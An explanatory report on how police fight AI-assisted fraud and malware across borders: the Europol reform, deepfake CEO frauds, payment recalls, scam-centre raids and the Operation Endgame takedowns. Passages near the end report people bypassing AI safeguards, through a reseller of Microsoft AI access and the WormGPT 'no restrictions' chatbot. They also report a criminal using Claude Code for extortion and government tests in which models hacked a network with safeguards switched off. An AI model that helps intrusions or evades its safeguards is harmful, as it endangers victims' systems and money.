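On 24 June 2026 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed replacing the 2016 regulation that governs Europol. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) argues that police still work too much along national lines and see only parts of each criminal network. An evaluation covering 2017 to 2024 found that countries supplied data to Europol unevenly and did not always integrate its support into their investigations.

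The main proposals are:

- a shared data space in which investigators from different countries could work on the same case;
- Europol support offices inside the member countries' national units, with Europol staff who have worked for national forces;
- a power to ask countries for an urgent freeze when criminals are about to move their assets;
- a yearly assessment of how much information each country provides;
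- wider rules on whose personal data Europol may process.

In its internal security strategy, the Commission promised to make Europol "a truly operational police agency", according to The Next Web's *EU moves to turn Europol into an operational police force*. The proposal is more limited than that phrase suggests. The Commission says it gives Europol no coercive powers, which would require a treaty change. Even under the new rules on freezing, Europol would only make the request, and a national authority would decide.

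Critics think the balance would still shift. In EDRi's *Proposed Europol reform dangerously erodes privacy, automates surveillance, and sidelines oversight* (2026), the Protect Not Surveil coalition argues that the plan exceeds the supporting role the treaties allow. Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026) objects to the amount of personal data Europol could reach. An agency without any power of arrest can gain considerable practical influence if its staff work inside national investigations and hold information that national officers lack. Whether one sees that influence as a danger or as the purpose of the reform depends largely on how much one trusts the supervision, which the Commission says it has strengthened.

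The proposal would need about €1.053 billion in additional EU funding, and member countries would spend about €590 million over the first seven years. The coalition's figure is €3 billion, which probably includes Europol's existing budget. Most of the money depends on the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments and the Parliament have yet to settle.

None of this is law yet, because the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must both approve the text. They are considering it alongside a revision of Eurojust's rules, according to the European Parliament's *New Europol Regulation* (2026). In October 2026 the Council was still discussing it theme by theme, and a list of EU documents kept by the Austrian Parliament includes a working paper of 21 October on Europol's operational role. Europol's new executive director, Jürgen Ebner, whose appointment was announced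 on 3 December in the Council of the EU's *Europol* (2026), will have to see the reform through.

### What only national police can do

INTERPOL and Europol are small. Each has a staff in the low thousands at most, and neither has spent as much as €300 million a year in recent years. The FBI employs more than 30,000 people and spends roughly $10 billion a year, although it covers far more than cross-border crime. The UK's NCA, which deals with serious and organised crime, has more than 5,000 staff, more than twice as many as Europol.

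The FBI differs from INTERPOL and Europol in size, but the difference in powers matters more. An FBI agent can open a case without asking another government, obtain a search warrant from an American judge and arrest a suspect in the United States. Federal prosecutors can then charge the suspect. Many large technology companies are American, so an American court can also order them to hand over records that foreign police need. The FBI has offices in dozens of embassies, but its agents there cannot make arrests and work through the host country's police.

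The UK's National Crime Agency runs the country's INTERPOL bureau, and its officers can also make arrests and carry out searches. It can therefore act on a request from abroad itself, or at least pass it to a local force. In countries where the national bureau is a small office with little influence over investigators, a request can stop there. The Hong Kong assembly revised the quality standards for national bureaus, which may help if governments also provide the staff.

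Eswatini, a lower-middle-income country in southern Africa, has far fewer resources. Yet during First Light its police had to deal with a gang that posed as Brazil's federal police on video calls, using uniforms and a replica police station it had built, and persuaded people to transfer money for "safekeeping". Brazilian police could investigate the victims' payments, and INTERPOL could connect the two forces, but only Eswatini's authorities could raid the premises and seize the 240 electronic devices that Infosecurity Magazine reports.

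They also have to analyse what is on those devices, or find someone who can. INTERPOL's African survey found that few forensic units on the continent know much about AI-driven threats. The FBI and the NCA can often call their own liaison officer in the country concerned. A small force has few such contacts, so it probably gains more from INTERPOL's network and technical help than a large agency does.

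## How do police stop deepfake fraud and automated scams across borders?

Hong Kong's large, well-equipped police force learned of one of the best-known deepfake frauds only after the money had gone. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email, seemingly from the chief financial officer in the United Kingdom, inviting him to a group video call about confidential transactions. He was suspicious at first but, according to the design magazine Dezeen, felt reassured when the other people on the call looked and sounded like colleagues he recognised. He then sent the fraudsters HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) in 15 transfers.

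Police believed that the call was a recording. According to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, the criminals had downloaded public video clips and voice recordings of the finance chief and used them to make a fake meeting in advance. Nobody on the screen could respond to the employee, so a simple question to one of the "colleagues" might have exposed the scam. The fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining instructions through a messaging app.

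The employee discovered the fraud when he checked with head office. Fortune (2024) reports that the company began its own inquiries about a week after the first contact. By the time police received a report on 29 January, all 15 transfers had gone through, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). The money went first to five bank accounts in Hong Kong, so local police could have frozen it without foreign help if they had known in time.

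Police were still investigating the case in June 2024. Neither they nor Arup appears to have announced an arrest, a prosecution or any recovery of the money since then.

Hong Kong police have done better against gangs working in the city, where they can get to the suspects and their computers. In August 2023 they arrested nine people on suspicion of using face-swapping software and stolen identities to obtain loans worth HK$200,000. The Record reports that they also raided the headquarters of a deepfake romance scam with victims in Hong Kong, mainland China, Taiwan, India and Singapore.

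### How police recall a payment

A bank can ask for a transfer back, but it cannot take money out of an account at another bank. Somebody at the receiving end has to block the account before the criminals empty it. In the invented case of the accountant in country A, whose payment went to a bank in country D, a recall would work roughly like this:

1. Her firm gives its bank and the police the account number, the amount and the time of the transfer.
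2. Her bank asks the receiving bank to hold or return the money, while police trace where it went.
3. A's national central bureau alerts D's bureau through I-GRIP (Global Rapid Intervention of Payments), a channel for stop-payment requests that INTERPOL launched in 2022.
4. D's police contact the bank, or whichever authority can order a freeze, and the bank blocks what is left. If some of the money has moved to another country, police have to send a new request there.
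5. D's authorities decide under their own law whether to return the money, and to whom.

I-GRIP mainly speeds up the third step. INTERPOL cannot freeze an account itself, and a fast message helps little in a country where police need weeks to get a court order.

In early 2026, police in Singapore and Oman used I-GRIP to block a $6.6 million transfer after criminals impersonated a supplier to a Singapore commodity trading firm, according to INTERPOL's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust* (2026). INTERPOL did not say whether the criminals used AI or whether the firm got its money back. INTERPOL's *USD 439 million recovered in global financial crime operation* describes an earlier case in which a South Korean steel company sent $3.91 million to an account in Dubai before noticing that some shipping documents were forged. Korean and Emirati police recovered the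 full amount.

INTERPOL's *More than 1,000 arrests and USD 27 million intercepted* shows how the channel's predecessor worked. Fraudsters posing as a Colombian company's legal representative ordered it to send more than $16 million to two Chinese bank accounts. The company had sent half before it realised the order was fraudulent. The Colombian authorities contacted INTERPOL through their bureau in Bogotá, which worked with the bureaus in Beijing and Hong Kong to intercept more than 94 per cent of the money.

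By 2023, countries had used I-GRIP to intercept more than $200 million, according to INTERPOL. That matters a great deal to the victims, but it is a tiny part of what fraudsters take worldwide.

### Why hours matter

Criminals usually have the first payment sent to a money mule, someone who lets them use a bank account to receive money and pass it on. Each further transfer may involve another bank and another country.

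A case from November 2026 shows how one extra transfer can reduce the amount police are able to seize. On 17 November, the Singaporean bank DBS alerted police to a suspicious payment of $9.82 million from an American company. Almost immediately, $3.97 million of it was transferred to Hong Kong. The Singapore police concluded that the receiving account belonged to a mule, secured the money still in it and alerted police in Hong Kong. They also asked the FBI to warn the company. The next day, a second payment of $14.5 million from the same company reached another mule account, and police seized all of it.

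AsiaOne's *Singapore, HK police, FBI and DBS Bank seize $28.9m* (2026) puts the total seized at $22.3 million. The figures imply that police secured all the money still in the first accounts, but only about half of what had reached Hong Kong. AsiaOne describes the case as an investment-related scam and does not mention AI.

The Singapore police credited FRONTIER+, a platform set up in 2024 through which anti-scam units share intelligence and intercept payments. Its members include Hong Kong, Malaysia, Thailand and South Korea, and UNB's *2026 INTERPOL General Assembly to be held in Hong Kong* (2026) puts the total at 13 jurisdictions. A small group of units that deal with each other every week can probably act faster than two national bureaus that rarely do. But such a platform cannot help much when money goes to a country outside the group, unless members have good contacts there.

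Two police forces can also recover stolen money by contacting each other directly. On 26 October 2026, a petrochemical company in Singapore reported that fraudsters had used spoofed emails to trick it into sending $12.8 million to Cambodia. Cambodia's police worked with the country's central bank to freeze and return the money, and both forces announced the recovery three days later, according to Xinhua's *12.8 mln USD recovered in business email compromise scam targeting Singapore firm* (2026) and AsiaOne's *Police recover $16.4m lost by petrochemical company to business email compromise scam* (2026). Police choose which cases to announce, so these successes don't show how often recalls work.

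Cryptocurrency transfers are harder to stop because they do not need a bank. Anyone with a wallet's private key, a secret number that authorises payments, can move the money at any time, and a completed transfer cannot be reversed. If only the suspect holds the key, police may have no company to send a freezing order to.

In Thailand, police found that more than $122.5 million had passed through a 20-year-old suspect's crypto wallet in ten months. The launderers had swapped money from romance scams between cryptocurrencies and blockchains. To trace this money, investigators have to match each payment that leaves one ledger with the one that appears on another.

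Police have a better chance of stopping the money when criminals use an exchange, a company that holds cryptocurrency for customers and converts it into ordinary money. An exchange can freeze an account much as a bank does, and INTERPOL's *USD 300 million seized and 3 500 suspects arrested* describes investigators using I-GRIP to do this. INTERPOL says police blocked 1,023 accounts at exchanges in a later operation. The issuers of some dollar-linked coins can also freeze them remotely. Because most blockchains are public, investigators can often trace the money long after it is too late to stop it.

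Many frauds move money through both bank accounts and cryptocurrency. IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO* (2026) describes a case in which a fake chairman on a WhatsApp call persuaded a chief executive to authorise a transfer of $36.3 million. The money went to overseas bank accounts and cryptocurrency wallets, and police seized only part of it.

### First Light and Serengeti III

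INTERPOL also coordinates operations in which many countries act against fraud during the same few weeks or months. Police and security companies first share intelligence about suspects, accounts and servers. Each national force then makes its own arrests and freezes accounts at home, and INTERPOL adds up the results. Three operations ended in 2026:

| Operation | Dates | Countries | Arrests | Money intercepted or recovered |
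|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Card 2.0 | 8 December 2025 to 30 January 2026 | 16 | 651 | over $4.3 million |
| First Light 2026 | 15 January to 30 April 2026 | 97 (including territories) | 5,811 | $293 million |
| Serengeti III | 29 June to 31 August 2026 | 21 | 1,462 | over $105 million |

First Light dealt with social engineering, which means tricking people into handing over money or confidential information. Police blocked 31,014 bank accounts and identified more than 142,000 victims. At a public event in Macao, officers giving anti-fraud advice discovered that a participant was being defrauded at the time and stopped them from sending almost $372,000.

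Serengeti III involved 20 African countries and the United States, and covered ransomware as well as fraud. INTERPOL's *Cybercrime crackdown in Africa nets 1,462 arrests, recovers over USD 105 million* (2026) links the crimes to 65,929 victims and losses of more than $385 million. Pogorelec's *Africa cybercrime crackdown nets 1,462 arrests and over $105 million* (2026) describes a malicious loan app in Tanzania, a car-import fraud in Gabon and a Nigerian suspect who had collected about 2.1 million email addresses. Investigators in Angola closed two illegal cryptocurrency mines.

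INTERPOL has not published how many of these arrests, or how much of the money, involved AI. It did not mention AI when it announced First Light, or in *Major operation in Africa targeting online scams nets 651 arrests* (2026), on Red Card 2.0. For Serengeti III, it described AI as part of the general threat in Africa but did not say what share of the cases involved it. Franck Kié, a cybersecurity consultant, said in allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026) that AI multiplies what cybercriminals can do, but he gave no count of cases. One of the most elaborate impersonations uncovered in First Light, by the gang in Eswatini, used a physical replica of a police station with fake uniforms, signs and equipment.

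National figures often have the same gap. A legislator asked the Hong Kong government how many blackmail cases since 2025 had involved deepfakes. The government's reply, *LCQ11* (July 2026), reports 2,143 blackmail cases between January 2025 and May 2026 but gives no figure for those involving AI, because police regard AI as a tool, not a category of crime. Arrest totals therefore cannot show whether police are keeping up with criminals' use of AI.

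### Raids on scam centres

A raid on a scam centre can leave police with hundreds of detainees at once. During Serengeti III, Ugandan authorities arrested 365 foreign nationals from two fraud rings that had sold fictitious investments to pensioners in Asia. Sri Lanka arrested hundreds of suspects during First Light, and Palau deported 22 people who had worked in two connected scam centres in hotels.

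Some of the detainees may be trafficked workers lured by offers of well-paid jobs abroad. INTERPOL (2025) reports that people held in scam centres against their will often suffer violence, including torture and rape, but that not everyone working in these centres is a trafficking victim.

The UN's protocol on human trafficking covers recruiting or holding people by means such as force or deception in order to exploit them. A victim's consent does not count if the trafficker used those means to get it. Someone who answered a false job advertisement, and whose employer then took his passport and beat him, may therefore be a trafficking victim even though he has defrauded other people.

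To find out, officers need to interview each worker away from the managers, with an interpreter, and look for signs such as confiscated passports, locked dormitories, injuries and debts to the employer. This is hard to do for 365 people while the law limits how long police can hold them. Deporting everyone is much quicker, but trafficked workers may go home without help, and investigators may lose the witnesses who could identify the owners.

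Governments also try to free people held abroad. Hong Kong's law enforcement agencies received 28 reports of residents held in South-East Asia between 2023 and January 2025. According to the Hong Kong government's *Govt follows up on scam farm cases* (2025), 19 had returned, and officials believed eight of the others were in Myanmar and one in Cambodia. INTERPOL's 2025 assembly called for standard emergency procedures to find, rescue and repatriate such people.

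Raids can also push scam operations elsewhere. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime warned in 2025 that South-East Asian groups were responding to crackdowns by moving to remote areas and other parts of the world. INTERPOL found that traffickers had taken people from more than 60 countries into scam centres, including centres far from South-East Asia. The centres in Uganda and Palau fit this pattern, although a gang may also open an office abroad for cheaper workers or a better internet connection. If chatbots take over more of the conversations, gangs will need fewer workers and may find it easier to move.

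This is a good reason to go after the people who supply and finance many centres at once. A gang that loses a building can rent another, but it may take longer to replace a trusted money launderer. In March 2026 INTERPOL launched Operation Shadow Storm, a task force funded by the British Home Office. *Global fraud summit told AI scams and sextortion are driving industrial-scale crime* (Kaye, 2026) reports that the task force targets the infrastructure behind scam centres and the groups that connect online fraud with hacking and trafficking. It also uses I-GRIP to help stop payments.

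Governments can also freeze the owners' wealth. In October 2025 the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on Chen Zhi, the chairman of Prince Group, a large Cambodian company, and on people and businesses connected with him. These sanctions block a target's property in the country that imposes them and forbid people there to do business with him. A government can impose them without an arrest or a criminal trial, so they are faster than a prosecution but give the target less chance to defend himself.

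American prosecutors also charged Chen with running scam compounds that used forced labour, and asked a court to confiscate about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion. The company denied wrongdoing. The United States already controlled the bitcoin, so it could pursue the money without holding Chen. Cambodia arrested him in January 2026 and sent him to China rather than the United States.

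### A $129 million deepfake case

In November 2026 American prosecutors announced charges against three men accused of using deepfakes to steal about $129 million from companies around the world. The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. That wording follows an order from President Trump, according to Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026).

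The alleged method resembles the Arup fraud but adds another deception. *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* (Greig, 2026) reports that the men imitated a chief executive's voice or face and asked an employee to help with a confidential deal. They then told the employee to speak to the lawyers handling it, whom they also impersonated with AI. The second call might have reassured an employee who doubted the first. The alleged victims include hospitals in Missouri and California, a Rhode Island bank and a British technology company that lost more than $11 million.

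The money went to accounts in the United States, Spain, Portugal, Greece, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and China, among other places, before the group converted it into cryptocurrency. Prosecutors say the scheme ran from 2024 to 2026. Spanish police arrested two of the men in June and August 2026, and British police arrested the third in September. In November all three extradition requests were still pending. One of the men arrested in Spain is Spanish, so Spain has to decide whether to surrender its own citizen. None of the accusations has yet been tested at trial.

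In August 2025 Ghana extradited three men to the United States over romance and email frauds that allegedly took more than $100 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ghanaian Nationals Extradited for Roles in $100M Romance and Wire Fraud Ring*. A fourth suspect remained at large. Cases are simpler when the defendants live in the country that wants to try them. The US Department of Justice's *Transnational Email Fraud Scheme Nets Prison Terms for Four Defendants* covers the sentencing of four people who stole more than $38 million from victims in the United States and abroad. Prosecutors listed all four as living in the United States.

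### Should banks, telecoms firms and platforms pay?

Police often depend on a company to notice a fraud before the victim does, as DBS did in November. Governments can require companies to look for fraud, and some also make companies pay when they miss it.

Banks can check for unusual payments, delay them and investigate accounts that seem to belong to money mules. Some are testing software to recognise deepfakes. Liang (2026), in *Hong Kong banks test AI deepfake detection in HKMA sandbox*, reports that Ping An claims more than 96 per cent accuracy in a trial supervised by Hong Kong's banking regulator. That figure alone does not show that the software is useful. If one video call in 10,000 were fake and the software wrongly flagged 4 per cent of genuine calls, the bank would get about 400 false alarms for every fake call.

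Telecoms firms can block foreign calls that display a domestic number, and can check who buys SIM cards. Hong Kong requires buyers to register under their real names. Police there still recorded 20,760 deception cases in the first half of 2025, 4.3 per cent more than a year earlier, according to figures a legislator cites in the government's *LCQ9* of October 2025. Registration may have prevented some frauds, but criminals can avoid it by calling from abroad or through an app.

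Advertising platforms can check who pays for advertisements and remove fraudulent ones. By May 2024 Hong Kong police had found or received reports of 21 deepfake videos impersonating officials or celebrities, and platforms removed all of them when the police asked. Digital Watch's *Hong Kong details rules on online advertisements* reports that the government considers its existing laws on false advertising and deception sufficient for such material. Those laws mostly punish the advertiser, who may be abroad.

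Countries that make companies share the losses have chosen quite different rules:

- Since October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to reimburse most people whom a fraudster tricks into making a payment, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. Customers can lose this protection through gross negligence.
- Since December 2024, a bank in Singapore has had to cover losses from certain phishing scams if it neglected specific duties, such as sending alerts. If the bank did its part but a telecoms firm did not, the telecoms firm pays. Otherwise the customer bears the loss.
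- Australia passed a law in 2025 that provides for duties on banks, telecoms firms and digital platforms, with heavy fines for those that fail to meet them.

None of this would have helped Arup much, because the British scheme protects only individuals, very small businesses and small charities, and Singapore's does not cover payments the customer authorised.

The main argument for making companies pay is that they can often prevent fraud more cheaply than the victim can. A customer hears one convincing voice, but the receiving bank can see that a new account has just taken in ten large payments from strangers. Making companies bear the loss gives them a reason to look for such signs. Deepfakes strengthen this argument because it is hard to call someone careless for trusting a face and voice that most people would have trusted. Platforms can also earn money from scam advertisements. Reuters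 reported in November 2025 that Meta had internally projected that about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad.

Opponents reply that people who expect a refund may take less care, and some will invent a fraud to claim one. Banks may also become too cautious, delaying honest payments or closing the accounts of customers who look risky. All customers ultimately pay for the refunds, while the criminals keep the money. Banks add that they often pay for frauds that began with an advertisement or phone call they could not stop.

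An important choice is whether companies must pay for every fraud or only for those they had a fair chance to prevent. The second rule seems fairer to companies and gives them a clearer reason to improve. EU lawmakers took this approach in a provisional agreement in November 2025, which would require a platform to compensate banks if it knew about fraudulent content and left it up. But under this approach, a victim may get nothing if every company followed the rules and the deception still worked.

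Either rule is hard to apply to cross-border payments. Britain can split a loss between two firms because it regulates both, but its scheme does not cover transfers abroad. Country A could make the accountant's bank refund her firm, but it cannot make the bank in country D that opened the mule's account pay half.

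## How do police act against AI-assisted malware?

AI-assisted malware is harmful software that someone wrote, adapted or operated with the help of an AI model. Police act against it the same way they act against other malware. They look for suppliers whose services many attackers share, and disable those suppliers' servers in several countries at about the same time. Police used this method before criminals had chatbots, and it changes little when AI helps write the code. AI may make more difference if it lets attackers manage without the suppliers.

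### Who does what in the malware market

Few ransomware attackers do everything themselves. The work is usually divided among people who may know each other only by nickname:

- Developers write the malware and update it when security software starts to recognise it. Many rent it out for a fee or a share of the ransom.
- Access sellers break into computers and sell the way in. Some sell passwords collected by an infostealer, a program that copies logins from infected machines.
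- Affiliates rent ransomware, attack a victim with it and demand the money.
- Hosting firms supply the servers. Related businesses sell proxy services, which hide an attacker by routing his traffic through other people's devices.
- Launderers disguise where the ransom came from, usually by moving cryptocurrency around.

According to the Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026), the people behind a program called Gootloader infected at least 25,000 computers from 2018 onwards and sold ransomware groups access to them. At least 44 American ransomware victims lost about $28.8 million as a result.

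Europol counted more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025. The number of separate gangs may well be smaller, because many people work under several brands.

Police have targeted most of these suppliers. Greig's *DOJ* (2026) mentions the closure of websites where developers checked whether antivirus programs would catch their malware. In March 2026, eight countries acted against a proxy service that used infected devices, according to Eurojust's *Servers used for cybercrime around the world taken down* (2026). In November 2025, Swiss and German police seized the servers of Cryptomixer, a laundering service that had handled more than €1.3 billion in bitcoin. Law360's *'Bulletproof Hosting' Providers Indicted For Aiding Hacks* reports charges in Ohio against three Russians whose hosting services allegedly helped attackers cause more than $62 million in losses.

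### Where AI helps

AI can help with nearly every job in this market, from writing code to sorting stolen files. Europol reports that ransomware services have begun to offer AI features to attract affiliates, and that criminals adapt language models by feeding them malware samples and guides.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency that advises on defence against hacking, has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers are using AI agents within software designed for authorised security testing. The NCSC said none of the weaknesses the attackers exploit are new. AI makes the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

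Three weeks earlier, experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more software flaws, even though AI was helping companies find and fix record numbers of them, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The two statements are compatible because attackers can use AI for break-ins they would otherwise have carried out by hand, and many break-ins need only a stolen password.

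### What AI companies see, and whom they tell

AI companies sometimes notice an attack before the police do. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal also used it to help choose which files to take and how much to demand for not publishing them. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

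Anthropic closed the accounts, built new tools to detect similar activity and gave technical details of the attack to the authorities, but it did not report an arrest.

The same report described a seller, apparently based in Britain, who offered ransomware on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic thought he could not have written working malware without its model. It banned the account and alerted its partners, but again reported no arrest. In principle, this case was easier for police, because supplying such software for use in attacks is a crime in Britain and British officers could arrest a seller living there. But they would still have needed to identify him, and Anthropic did not say whether it knew his name.

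If a company closes an account immediately, it may protect the next victim, but it also warns the offender. Police might prefer to watch the offender's activity for another week. Companies normally make this decision themselves, and closing the account seems right when an attack is in progress. Laws on evidence held abroad determine how investigators obtain the records afterwards.

Many attackers never appear in an AI company's records. The NCSC says they use "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Anyone can run an open model on their own computer, so no company sees the requests. A reseller sells access to a commercial model, often obtained with someone else's credentials, in which case the company's records show the wrong customer.

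In 2024, a group used stolen Microsoft customer credentials to resell access to the company's AI services with the safeguards bypassed. Microsoft sued, and in February 2025 it named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The buyers had mostly made illicit images, but a malware developer could use the same kind of service. Because the case was civil, it could lead to a website being shut down but not to a prison sentence.

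### Prosecutions

In May 2024, police in Tokyo arrested a 25-year-old man who had made malware with the help of several free chatbots. He had no training in computing and had hidden his purpose from the chatbots. He told police that he wanted to make money from ransomware, though they found no sign that he had attacked anyone. In October, a court gave him a three-year suspended sentence.

Prosecutors used Japan's existing offence of creating a computer virus, so they did not need a law about AI. The case was unusually simple because the man, his devices and the court were all in the same country.

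It is harder to convict someone for selling a criminal chatbot. In 2023, the seller of WormGPT, one of the first such chatbots to become widely known, advertised it on a hacking forum as a model without restrictions. He closed it that August after the journalist Brian Krebs wrote about him, and no criminal charges appear to have followed. He had told Krebs that he was starting to block requests about ransomware. A defendant like him can argue that he sold an uncensored chatbot to adults and never meant it for attacks.

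### How a takedown works

Operation Endgame is a series of joint actions by European and North American authorities against malware that gives ransomware gangs access to victims' computers. In its latest phase, announced on 12 November 2026, nine countries acted against Gootloader, the infostealer StealC, and CastleRAT, which lets an attacker control a computer remotely. Otto (2026) reports in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* that police seized 235 servers and 257 domains.

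Investigators begin such an operation by mapping the network. They and security companies can run a copy of the malware on an isolated computer and record which servers it contacts. These servers are often only relays, so police ask the hosting firm who rents them and what they connect to. Each server police copy may reveal others. Dutch police say Gootloader eluded them for a long time because its operators kept changing how it worked.

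Next, prosecutors need court orders in every country that has part of the network. A Dutch order covers servers in the Netherlands, and an American order covers domains whose registry is in the United States. That includes every .com address, so an American court can take away a gang's .com address even if the gang and its servers are elsewhere. Before an earlier phase in June 2026, Eurojust brought the authorities together to plan the action, according to its *Operation Endgame continues* (2026).

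The seizures then have to happen close together. If Dutch police had removed Gootloader's 14 servers a week before the Americans seized its domains, the operators could have pointed those domains at new servers. The authorities set aside a few days for the seizures, such as 15 to 19 June.

Police also cleaned 681 websites that Gootloader's operators had hacked to spread the malware. The owners of these sites are victims, and deleting malware from a site alters someone else's computer. In the United States, the FBI did this with a court's permission. If the computer is abroad, the local authorities have to delete the malware themselves or agree to its deletion.

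The servers held about 6.4 million stolen logins. Police are passing these to services such as HaveIBeenPwned, a website where people can check whether criminals have their details. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit group, is working with internet providers to find infected computers. Changing a stolen password makes it useless to anyone who bought it, even if police never catch the thief. But many victims will never check, and if a victim's computer is still infected, the thief may get the new password too.

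The last step is to charge the people responsible. The results have varied a good deal:

| Endgame phase | Servers taken down | Suspects |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | more than 300 | 20 charged, with international arrest warrants |
| November 2025 | 1,025 | one main suspect arrested, in Greece |
| June 2026 | 326 | no arrests mentioned |
| November 2026 | 235 | no arrests announced |

Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025) reports the charges of May 2025. Reyes (2026), in *Operation Endgame hits Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC*, notes the lack of arrests in the latest phase. However, the Dutch police announcement, *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (Politie, 2026), mentions investigative action against Gootloader's main suspect.

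Some of the people charged may never stand trial, because they live in safe havens. Charges can still be worth bringing, because a suspect with an international warrant risks arrest whenever he travels, and customers may avoid a seller whose real name and messages are in police files.

StealC was also a target in June. Dutch police have watched continuously for new StealC servers since then. By November the authorities had removed 102, including 80 taken down by the Dutch. The operators were evidently able to rebuild, at least for a while.

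None of the announcements about the November phase attributes the malware to AI, and Gootloader existed before any chatbot could have written it. Endgame is therefore good evidence of how police dismantle malware networks, but it provides little evidence of how they would cope if AI made such networks much quicker to replace.

### Synergia III

INTERPOL's Operation Synergia III ran from 18 July 2025 to 31 January 2026 in 72 countries and territories. INTERPOL's *45,000 malicious IP addresses taken down in international cyber operation* (2026) reports 94 arrests, with another 110 people still under investigation.

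An IP address is a number that identifies a device on the internet. To take one down, a hosting firm or internet provider usually disconnects whatever is using it. Police seized only 212 devices and servers, so in most cases the criminals lost a connection rather than a machine. They can often rent a replacement within minutes, though they may lose whatever they had running.

Synergia III targeted phishing (deceptive messages that collect passwords or card details), malware and ransomware, but the cases INTERPOL described were mostly fraud. Bangladesh arrested 40 people over loan scams, job scams and similar schemes, and Togo arrested ten members of a group that hacked social media accounts and ran romance scams. Together, these account for more than half of the 94 arrests. INTERPOL did not say how many of the other arrests involved anyone who wrote or sold malware, or whether any suspect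 used AI.

The United States, Germany and the Netherlands did not participate, although all three have large hosting industries and took part in Endgame. This suggests a rough division of labour in which a small group of well-equipped forces spends months on a few important suppliers, while INTERPOL gives many more countries lists of addresses and suspects to act on at home. INTERPOL's approach probably catches fewer developers, but it reaches police forces that would seldom be included in an operation like Endgame.

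### A model that breaks in by itself

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published the results of its hardest hacking test so far, which used a simulated company network called Zero Energy. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

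The institute had not deliberately built a way into the network for the models to find. According to its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design had undergone a security review. As recently as April, the best any model had done was complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. A request for legal assistance can take months, so police have little chance of stopping an attack like this while it is happening. That job falls to the victim, the victim's security firm and perhaps the AI company.

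The test left out several things that would matter in a real crime:

- The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. OpenAI says that with them on, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its own tests of attempts to get round them, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Nobody was defending the network. A security team might have noticed the intrusion and cut it off.
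- A setup error gave the models a head start.
- The models did not have to collect a ransom, launder it or avoid arrest afterwards.

An open model of similar ability would have no company to enforce safeguards. The absence of safeguards in the institute's conditions would therefore be fairly realistic for a criminal using such a model.

An attacker with a capable AI model may need fewer partners, which would make police work harder. Investigators have often identified hackers through traces of their dealings with other people, such as a nickname used on two forums, a payment to an access seller or a quarrel with an affiliate. Someone who uses AI to break in without help doesn't need to pay an access seller, so he leaves fewer of these traces. Operations like Endgame would also stop fewer attacks if attackers relied less on shared suppliers.

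As far as public evidence shows, that has not yet happened on a large scale. In the summer of 2026, models from four AI companies reached real systems during security evaluations. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of them got in by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials. Infostealers like StealC supply such credentials, so removing StealC's servers could hinder AI agents as well as human attackers. Extortionists also still need a way to receive and launder money.

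Toshinobu Yasuhira, who heads INTERPOL's innovation centre, has wondered whether police should arrest the people who program an AI, the people who use it, or "the AI itself", according to Arab News' *Interpol backroom warriors fight cyber criminals ‘weaponizing’ AI* (2026). Prosecutors still need to identify a person who intended the intrusion.

### Relying on private firms

Private companies hold most of the technical data that these operations need. Security firms see attacks on their customers' computers, hosting firms know who rents a server, and AI companies have records of their users' requests. The security firms Group-IB, Trend Micro and S2W helped INTERPOL find malicious servers for Synergia III. More than 30 organisations supported the November 2025 phase of Endgame, according to Hackread's *Operation Endgame Dismental Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium Malware, seize 1025 servers*.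 Microsoft took part in the action against StealC the following June.

Police could not easily replace this help, but a security firm sees mainly its own customers' systems, which probably steers police towards threats to businesses that can afford protection. The firm also gains publicity from a successful operation and has little commercial reason to announce mistakes in its list of suspicious addresses. In Synergia II, an earlier operation, police took down 76 per cent of about 30,000 suspicious addresses, according to INTERPOL (2024). Outsiders cannot tell whether the rest had already gone offline, were in countries that did not act, or were harmless.

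Mistakes can harm innocent people, since many websites may share one address. In 2014 Microsoft persuaded an American court to give it control of 22 domains belonging to No-IP, a company whose service criminals had used to run malware. The court did not hear from No-IP first. Microsoft meant to block only the criminals, but a technical error also cut off many ordinary customers. Microsoft returned the domains within days.

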